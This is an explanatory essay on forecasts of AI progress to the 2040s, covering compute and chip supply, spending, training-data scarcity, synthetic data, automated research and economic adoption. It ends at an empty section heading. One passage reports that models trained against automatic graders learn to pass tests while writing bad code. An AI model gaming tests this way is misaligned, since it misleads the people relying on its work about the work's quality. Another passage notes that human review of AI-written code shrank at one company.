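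The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them would remain when the slowdown begins.

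With diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks at a 50% success rate rises from two years to seven. At a seven-month doubling time, models would have reached one-week tasks around the start of 2028, so a seven-year delay moves the date to about 2035. METR found in November 2026 that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. If that result is correct, this version of the forecast was wrong.

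The recent doubling time of 3.6 months is also hard to fit into the basic model. Total compute for research and training would have had to grow about twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, for example sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. A single company might manage that briefly by buying a larger share of the world's chips. But new training methods or AI's own research work, which the model leaves out, could also explain the shorter doubling time.

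Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption rules out an acceleration from software alone. An appendix adds human staff as a second input. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Machine researchers could multiply much faster than people. In the same formula, research labour that grew roughly tenfold a year would offset the whole loss. OpenAI's use of agents has recently grown faster than that, although an agent's hour is worth much less than a researcher's. The formula also sets no limit on what extra labour can do, so it overweights labour as much as the main model underweights it. The forecast of long delays is therefore most useful as an estimate of what happens if the sceptics are right about experiments.

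### Chips and electricity

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at 4.5-fold a year, so leading developers have had to use a growing share of the world's capacity for each run or train for longer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the AI chips in the world's data centres. If a company's chips grew 4.5-fold a year while the world's stock grew 3.3-fold, the company would own every chip in about seven years if it started with 10% of them, or about three if it started with 40%.

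Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining a logic die, which does the arithmetic, to high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could in principle get eight times as many logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and other products. They can't do the same for memory or packaging, where growth depends on new factories that take several years to build.

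Shortages also make spending a poor guide to computing power, because some of the money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its capital budget to higher memory prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that even with enough chips, slow memory and slow connections between thousands of chips can leave much of their capacity unused.

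On present trends, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current efforts can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, and that neither electricity nor chip production is likely to stop the growth before 2030 if investment continues.

Meeting the demand for electricity looks much harder in the 2030s. If the largest training run needed 10 gigawatts in 2030 and demand then doubled every year, a single run would need about 5,000 gigawatts in 2039. The world's power stations now produce an average of roughly 3,500 gigawatts in total.

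A data centre also needs a site and a grid connection, and local opposition can stop it from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled over such opposition in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, less than an eighth of what four companies plan to spend this year. So far cancellations have been more a nuisance to the industry than a limit on it, but opposition could grow as more data centres are built.

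Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that construction times also matter because investors won't commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They prefer to expand tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step. If a step takes 18 months, compute grows 4.6-fold a year. If larger data centres stretch each step to three years, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year.

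Developers also can no longer easily increase training compute by making training runs longer. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* said that some runs already took several months and expected growth in training compute to fall below fivefold a year.

### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this expansion. After their first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. By the end of October, their combined plans came to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

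The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion, at market exchange rates. If the four companies' spending went on growing by 77% a year, it would equal that amount after n years, where

725 × 1.77ⁿ = 126,300

n = ln(126,300 / 725) / ln 1.77 ≈ 9

| Spending as a share of 2026 world output | Year |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2026 |
| 1% | 2027 |
| 5% | 2030 |
| 10% | 2031 |
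| 100% | 2035 |

World output will also grow, but at the rate in the IMF projections this would delay the final date by less than a year.

By this calculation, spending can't keep growing at the 2026 rate for two decades in anything like today's economy. Growth would have to slow well before 2035, because people also need food, housing and other things. Spending could still grow very fast for several more years, since an investment of 1% or 2% of world output would be large but possible. The same limit doesn't apply to computing power, because a dollar buys more computing every year.

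But cheaper computing alone produces slow growth. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while funding rises, and would grow only 1.4-fold a year once funding levelled off. These systems might become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. If funding then levelled off, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. If funding still grew by 10% a year, it would take about 18.

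The four companies are already short of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, while their businesses brought in $498 billion in cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The spending rose 93% from a year earlier, but the cash rose only 24%. Google and Meta had stopped buying back their shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

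In the third quarter, capital spending at Google, Meta and Amazon exceeded the cash from their businesses by $45.2 billion. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. These figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which also reports that large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

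They can still borrow: LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. If that estimate covers the same four companies, their spending would rise by about 60%, already less than 77%.

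### Revenue that pays for more chips

Better AI can bring in more money, which buys more chips, which make AI better still. Demand is strong. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in a year, according to Finance.ua, and Microsoft's grew 48%, according to LaC News24. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still provide most of the money those companies spend. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the cost.

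An AI company can increase its revenue by drawing spending from other products, even if the economy doesn't grow. This works while AI is a small part of the economy, and could support a large expansion over the next few years. Once AI investment takes a substantial share of world output, it can't keep growing much faster than output.

At that point AI would have to make the whole economy grow faster. Suppose investment levels off at 5% of world output. If output grows by 4.6% a year in dollars, the average the IMF projects to 2031, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, computing power grows about 1.5-fold a year. If AI raised economic growth to 20% a year, far beyond anything the world economy has sustained, computing power would grow 1.7-fold. A return to 4.5-fold growth would therefore also require chips to get better or cheaper much faster than they do now.

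### AI that designs and builds chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways this might happen. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips make AI more capable, which speeds up the next round of research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials. The extra chips then help produce better AI and better robots.

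| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The chances apply after machines have taken over all the work in question and leave out regulation and conflict. With all three loops together, the chance of acceleration rises to about 90%.

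The slowest loop has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, if materials don't run short. Even small improvements in the robots then make each doubling faster than the last. In chip technology, the return to research has been about 5. Forethought expects it to be smaller but still above 1 if the amount of thinking increases but laboratories and equipment don't.

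These loops will probably start later than the one in software. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from expert to apprentice and never reaches an AI company's training data. Chip experiments also need physical equipment, and chip production needs advanced robots. Robotics has been a relatively slow-moving area of AI.

The delays matter greatly over twenty years. If each new generation of factories takes three years, only six generations can be completed by 2046. Even if each one doubled production, output would rise only 64-fold. For production alone to keep computing power growing 4.5-fold a year, each generation would have to produce about 90 times as much as the last. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays, perhaps drastically, but the first few generations would still have to be built at roughly today's speed.

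New chip designs can spread faster, because existing factories can often start making them soon. How quickly they affect total computing power depends on how many new chips the factories produce. When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old, so a better design soon makes a large difference. If capacity grew only 20% a year, about 17% would be new, and the same design would take much longer to make that much difference. A slowdown in production would therefore weaken the chip-technology loop too.

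That loop may also need a new kind of technology within the period. Forethought estimates that the present approach to chips has room for about a hundredfold improvement. At 1.4-fold a year, chips would reach that limit in roughly 14 years, and faster research would bring them to it sooner. The rest of the millionfold improvement depends on chips that approach the physical limits on energy use, and nobody yet knows how to manufacture them.

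Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until automated industry slowly speeds it up. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and there is a delay before better chips drive further progress. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before the surge in software ends.

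The gradual and bumpy scenarios deserve at least as much attention as the rapid one, because the return to software research is so close to the threshold. In those two scenarios, AI progress by 2046 depends heavily on how soon machines can help build chip factories and how much time they save.

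## The supply of data

AI companies need suitable training data as well as chips. If data runs short, extra computing power brings smaller gains, and faster researchers may not be able to make up the difference.

### What each stage of training needs

In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Larger models need more of it. A common rule is 20 tokens for each of the model's internal numbers, and training takes about six calculations per token for each of those numbers. If D is the number of tokens and C is training compute,

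C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20C/6)

Quadrupling the compute therefore only doubles the ideal amount of text. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that amount grows about 2.1-fold.

People then write questions with worked answers, or judge which of two answers is better. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, describes companies paying doctors and researchers with PhDs to do this in their own fields. Surge AI and Scale AI, which organise such work, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

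For reinforcement learning, developers supply practice tasks and a program that scores the results. One task might be to order the right item on a replica of a shopping website. The model produces its own attempts, but some must succeed, because training has nothing to reinforce on a task the model never solves. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some rewards.

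### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated when developers would have used all the public text people have written. It put the searchable web at about 510 trillion tokens and estimated that 10% to 40% of it, without duplicates, was good enough for training. Developers can also train on the same text several times, though each pass teaches the model less. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, the paper's central estimate. Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

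At the time, Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and the largest training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens after n years, where

15 × 2.4ⁿ = 300

n = ln 20 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.4

That points to the second half of 2027. The full forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, which also allowed for slower growth in computing power, gave a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. The forecast date was about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. The first version of the forecast, from 2022, gave 2026 as the date when high-quality text would run out, according to Fortune (2024).

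As of late 2026, nobody outside the leading companies knows how much unused text remains, because those companies don't publish the size of their training sets. If the old trend had continued, the largest sets would now contain about 150 trillion tokens, half the central estimate of the available text. So Elon Musk was probably premature in claiming in early 2025 that AI training had already "exhausted" human knowledge (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*).

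Good text seems to be getting scarcer. AI companies are buying used books in orders of up to a million copies, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. If a book contains 100,000 tokens, a million books add only 0.1 trillion tokens, so the companies presumably want them for their quality. New web pages are also less useful than old ones. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

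Data in some languages and subjects will run short much earlier than English web text. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Ways to stretch the supply

Repeating text can't delay the shortage much, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition. Private messages and closed social networks contain far more text than the searchable web, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy. Hiring writers would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

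AI models can write that much far more cheaply. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. However, a model trained on such *synthetic data* can inherit mistakes from the model that wrote it and produce less varied text.

Suppose one document in a hundred in a training set covers a rare disease. A model trained on this set writes 100 new documents, each with a 1% chance of covering the disease. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about the disease from those documents, and neither does any model trained on its output. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare material *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024, according to The AI Downside. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping human-written text in the training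 data, so the danger comes mainly from careless use of model-written text.

Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. A model can write a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, a program can discard the wrong ones, and the rest can be better training material than the model's average output. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules of chess determined who won each game. No program can check in the same way whether a legal argument or a management plan is good.

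Practice environments have a similar weakness. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that, on one programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model trained against such a grader learns to pass its tests but may still write some bad code. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

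Environments also take work to build. At one supplier that Reed describes, an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers would build about 50,000 a year. AI agents could multiply that number, although OpenAI's agents still failed at most such jobs in October.

### Better data or better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include any improvement that more training compute can't explain. Millidge argues that much of this improvement has come from better data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets that match the tasks models are tested on. He offers no detailed measurements and describes his evidence as experience in the field.

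The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In simplified form, they modelled a language model's error as

error = A / (N × n)^α + B / (D × d)^β

N is the size of the model and D is the amount of data. The multipliers n and d grow as methods improve, so a dataset of a given size becomes as useful as a larger one was before. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to more than 200 published results.

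Most of the gain in efficiency came from using data more efficiently. Between a 2012 network and a 2018 transformer, for example, this accounted for 29% of the total improvement, compared with 4% for using parameters more efficiently. The rest came from larger models and more data. Cunningham and colleagues take this result as a reason to think data won't become a bottleneck, because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same amount of data.

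But d rises whether a new algorithm learns more from each page or a developer replaces bad pages with good ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their model can't separate the two. Their result is therefore compatible with Millidge's view.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a later paper, comes closer to settling the question. It trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, so the two gains overlap.

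This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used about a five-millionth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and bigger models may benefit less from carefully chosen text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so the experiment couldn't measure the gain from switching to transformers, the largest that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now thinks most of the progress might come from better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he says he isn't sure the numbers support this, because studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very fast progress. He also notes that models improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

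The answer matters for automated research because some sources of progress would speed up much more than others:

| Source of past gains | What fast AI researchers could do | What would limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that learn more from the same data | Invent and test many more | Experiment compute |
| Better selection of existing text | Test many more filters and mixtures | The fixed stock of text |
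| New examples from experts | Write some of the examples themselves | Experts' time, where no program can check the answers |

Ryan Greenblatt replied to the experiment that much of the past work on data consisted of training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do well. This is a good reason to doubt that a larger role for data always means slower automated research. However, most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and choosing from a fixed archive can't bring gains forever.

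Millidge is more pessimistic about the third source. He thinks that if companies have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, models still lack a general ability to learn, and that covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. He now expects advanced AI slightly later than before.

### Outcomes that take calendar time

Some data doesn't exist until time has passed. Nobody can know how patients are doing a year after a treatment until the year is over. Faster researchers can design the study and analyse the results sooner, but the patients take just as long to recover.

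If a trial takes 30 days, a thousand copies of an AI researcher can start a thousand trials at once and have all the results after 30 days. One researcher running them one at a time would need 82 years. But a plan that needs ten successive trials, where each result determines what to try next, takes 300 days even with a million copies. Faster planning between the trials can't shorten those 300 days, as Amdahl's law implies. If each trial took a year, only 20 could be run in succession before 2046.

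Extra copies can sometimes run trials in parallel that would otherwise run one after another. Suppose the plan consists of ten choices, each among ten options that the researchers can list in advance. A thousand copies can test every combination of three choices at once, so they finish in four rounds, or 120 days. This doesn't work when a result raises a question that nobody thought of. Testing in parallel also requires a thousand groups of patients, fields or factories, which are much harder to copy than software.

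Researchers might avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. That works well where they know the rules, as in chess. Reed thinks it fails for markets, because people reveal their preferences only when they make real choices. He compares markets to a board game he plays, in which strategies he has prepared for weeks fail within minutes because the other players do unexpected things. He may be too pessimistic, since companies already use past sales to predict demand with some success. But they learn which predictions were wrong only when new sales figures arrive.

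### Narrow and broad capabilities

Because feedback is so uneven, AI could improve very quickly at some work and slowly at the rest. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the *narrow* capabilities that help improve AI algorithms could accelerate even if the *broad* ones that raise economic output do not.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency. In this invented example, efficiency doubles faster and faster, but each doubling helps broad capabilities half as much as the last:

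| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Narrow gain | Broad gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 6 months | 4 points | 2 points |
| Third | 3 months | 4 points | 1 point |

Narrow capabilities rise by 4, then 8, then 16 points a year, while broad capabilities rise by 4 points a year throughout. If the broad gains shrank faster than this, broad progress would slow even during an explosion in AI research.

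The gains could shrink in this way if data for broad work is scarce. A coding agent with a ten-minute test could complete 4,320 successive rounds of practice in the 30 days that one of the trials takes. However, Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Fast feedback is also available in mathematics and much of software engineering, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

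Reed makes the stronger claim that automating AI research won't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. He argues that models get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. For other jobs, he compares today's training to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games.

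The main reply is that automated researchers might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that even a very efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He also doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on.

His first answer is convincing for an AI used only inside a data centre, but less so for one that companies deploy. Suppose a thousand copies each see the outcome of one decision a day and share what they learn. A model that needs a million examples would take 1,000 days to collect them, while one that needs 10,000 would take ten days. Learning from fewer examples would then greatly speed up broad progress. But if each outcome takes a year to appear, both models would have to wait a year for their first example.

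The second answer is harder to judge. Researchers could test a learning algorithm on games or programming languages that are new to the model, and a computer could mark the results. Nobody knows whether an algorithm that does well on these tests would also learn to negotiate or run a company. Reed expects AI to learn such work mostly on the job, using data from customers willing to share it.

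## How quickly AI is put to use

A model may be able to do a job years before anyone lets it. AI's effects on medicine, work and living standards therefore depend both on how fast it improves and on how fast companies, hospitals and governments adopt it, and these rates could be very different.

### The compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects both to be fast. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks how much extra intelligence would help. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and AI could likewise run short of things other than intelligence. He lists five limits:

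- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very capable AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
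- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might, for instance, replace some animal experiments with tests on cells.

He is most specific about biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different copies of the AI could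 work on them at the same time.

At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments would still have to run in sequence.

New drugs also need clinical trials. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge trial. A drug with five times the effect generally needs only about a twenty-fifth as many patients. COVID vaccines were approved in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast.

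The vaccines are a favourable example, because researchers can quickly see who is protected during a pandemic. A treatment for ageing could take decades to test unless researchers find reliable early signs that it works. The argument from CRISPR also relies on hindsight, since it is easier to see that a discovery was within reach once someone has made it. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, argues in the other direction that nobody can be confident smarter AIs would not get past these limits.

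### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar claim about technology as a whole. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year, so AI's research effort could grow 25-fold a year. The paper describes this 2,400% growth as 600 times faster than the human rate. It hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people, it would soon do nearly all of it.

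Discoveries get harder, so a century of progress in a decade takes more than ten times the research effort. If effort grows 4% a year, a century of research adds up to about 1,260 years of work at the starting level. Fitting that into ten years would take an average of 126 times the current effort. The paper estimates that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in total, and brings more than 300 years of progress. A later passage puts the conservative case at ten-billion-fold, but even the smaller figure is far above 600-fold.

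This calculation covers only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs equipment and experiments, but they expect fast progress in fields such as mathematics to make up for slow progress elsewhere. AI systems doing research could also reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment very carefully. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

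The two-input formula used earlier for experiment compute gives a rough check. Suppose thinking has a weight of 70% and grows fivefold a year, while equipment and everything else stay fixed. The result depends on ρ, which measures how easily thinking can replace the other inputs:

| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | About 315 |
| ρ = 0 | About 200 |
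| ρ = −0.2 | About 90 |
| ρ = −0.4 | About 47 |
| ρ = −1 | About 20 |

The first row agrees with the paper's figure. A century of progress in a decade is still possible with moderate bottlenecks, but with severe ones progress is only twice as fast. More laboratories would raise these figures, and duplicated work would lower them. The figures are for inventions, which may take much longer to change how people live.

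### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a much slower forecast by treating the economy as a set of essential tasks. If a restaurant's cook became infinitely fast, it still couldn't serve more meals than its waiters could carry. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the total "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

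(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the paper sets at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer might be a third of the economy, and automating all of it would raise output by 19% (the paper gives 18%).

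The answer depends heavily on σ. For remote work, output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

The formula also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. In the remote-work example, they are half of the workforce, so moving them all to the remaining human tasks would double the number of people doing those tasks. If they did the tasks as well as the people already there, and σ were still 0.3, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining office workers as electricians and carers would take years, so 19% is more plausible at first and 48% later.

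Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. These results come from the preliminary version of March 2026:

| | Machines improve as they have across American business | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
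| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Long-run outcome | Growth approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

Even the slow scenario leads to extraordinary growth, but only after more than a century. The fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above US growth since then, so its dates already look too early.

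Critics mostly dispute how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth.

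The historical evidence isn't enough to determine when those bottlenecks will disappear. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Even a perfect record of the tasks taken over by tractors and spreadsheets might be a poor guide to a machine that can learn most office jobs. But Jones and Tonetti's reasoning shows why spectacular progress at some tasks could have little effect on total output for years.

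AI may cause harm before the last tasks are automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that someone who breaks one link can damage the whole chain, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that the large economic and social effects would take decades, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt.

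The main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is electricity. Inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor brought little benefit. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

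Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, since earlier technology had already made them fast. In law, both sides may use AI to write more documents, which makes each lawyer more productive without helping society much. They also argue that an AI that improves its own design wouldn't remove bottlenecks outside the AI itself, although they admit that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this.

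AI has some advantages over electric motors. A developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. An AI that can use a keyboard, read email and join calls could take over a remote worker's duties without the company needing a new building. It might even help redesign the company, and new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from using it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

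The ChatGPT example is also evidence that AI could be put to use faster than electric motors were. Use of reasoning models rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. OpenAI removed a barrier for everyone with one product change, which no maker of electric motors could have done. But a software update cannot change medical liability or how a hospital divides work among its staff.

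### What firms have gained so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes to one such question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, AI would reach 80% of firms in about ten years, or about seven if adoption follows the usual S-curve. Either way, most firms would use AI well before 2046, though some might use it for very little.

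Narayanan cites estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by less than 1%. Those estimates predate today's agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

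Programming gives a more detailed picture, because software companies record each step of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. With all three generations of tools, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, or 2.8 times as many. The gains shrank at each later step:

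| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes, with tools that complete lines of code | 40% |
| Saved code changes, after adding interactive agents | 140% |
| Saved code changes, after adding autonomous agents | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

App stores received moderately more new apps, but people didn't download or use more apps overall. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, which are a guess, the two-input formula then caps the gain at 26%, however much AI contributes. This cap is close to the measured 30%.

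People have limited time for apps, so downloads may instead be flat because new apps mostly take users from old ones. A better app could still be worth more to its users, but download counts wouldn't measure that.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output. The number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code, rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

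The company kept up by skipping human review more often. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, about nine times as many went through without human review. Changes written by AI took 22% longer to complete than others, but the company merged them just as often.

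*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites other studies that found similar problems. Many pull requests written by AI get no review, and in one set of 278,790 review conversations, AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. Companies can relieve this bottleneck by letting machines do more of the checking. How far they can safely go depends on how many serious mistakes the machines miss and how much harm those mistakes do, so a bank or a hospital can hand over less of the checking than a game maker can.

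### Rules, tests and pauses

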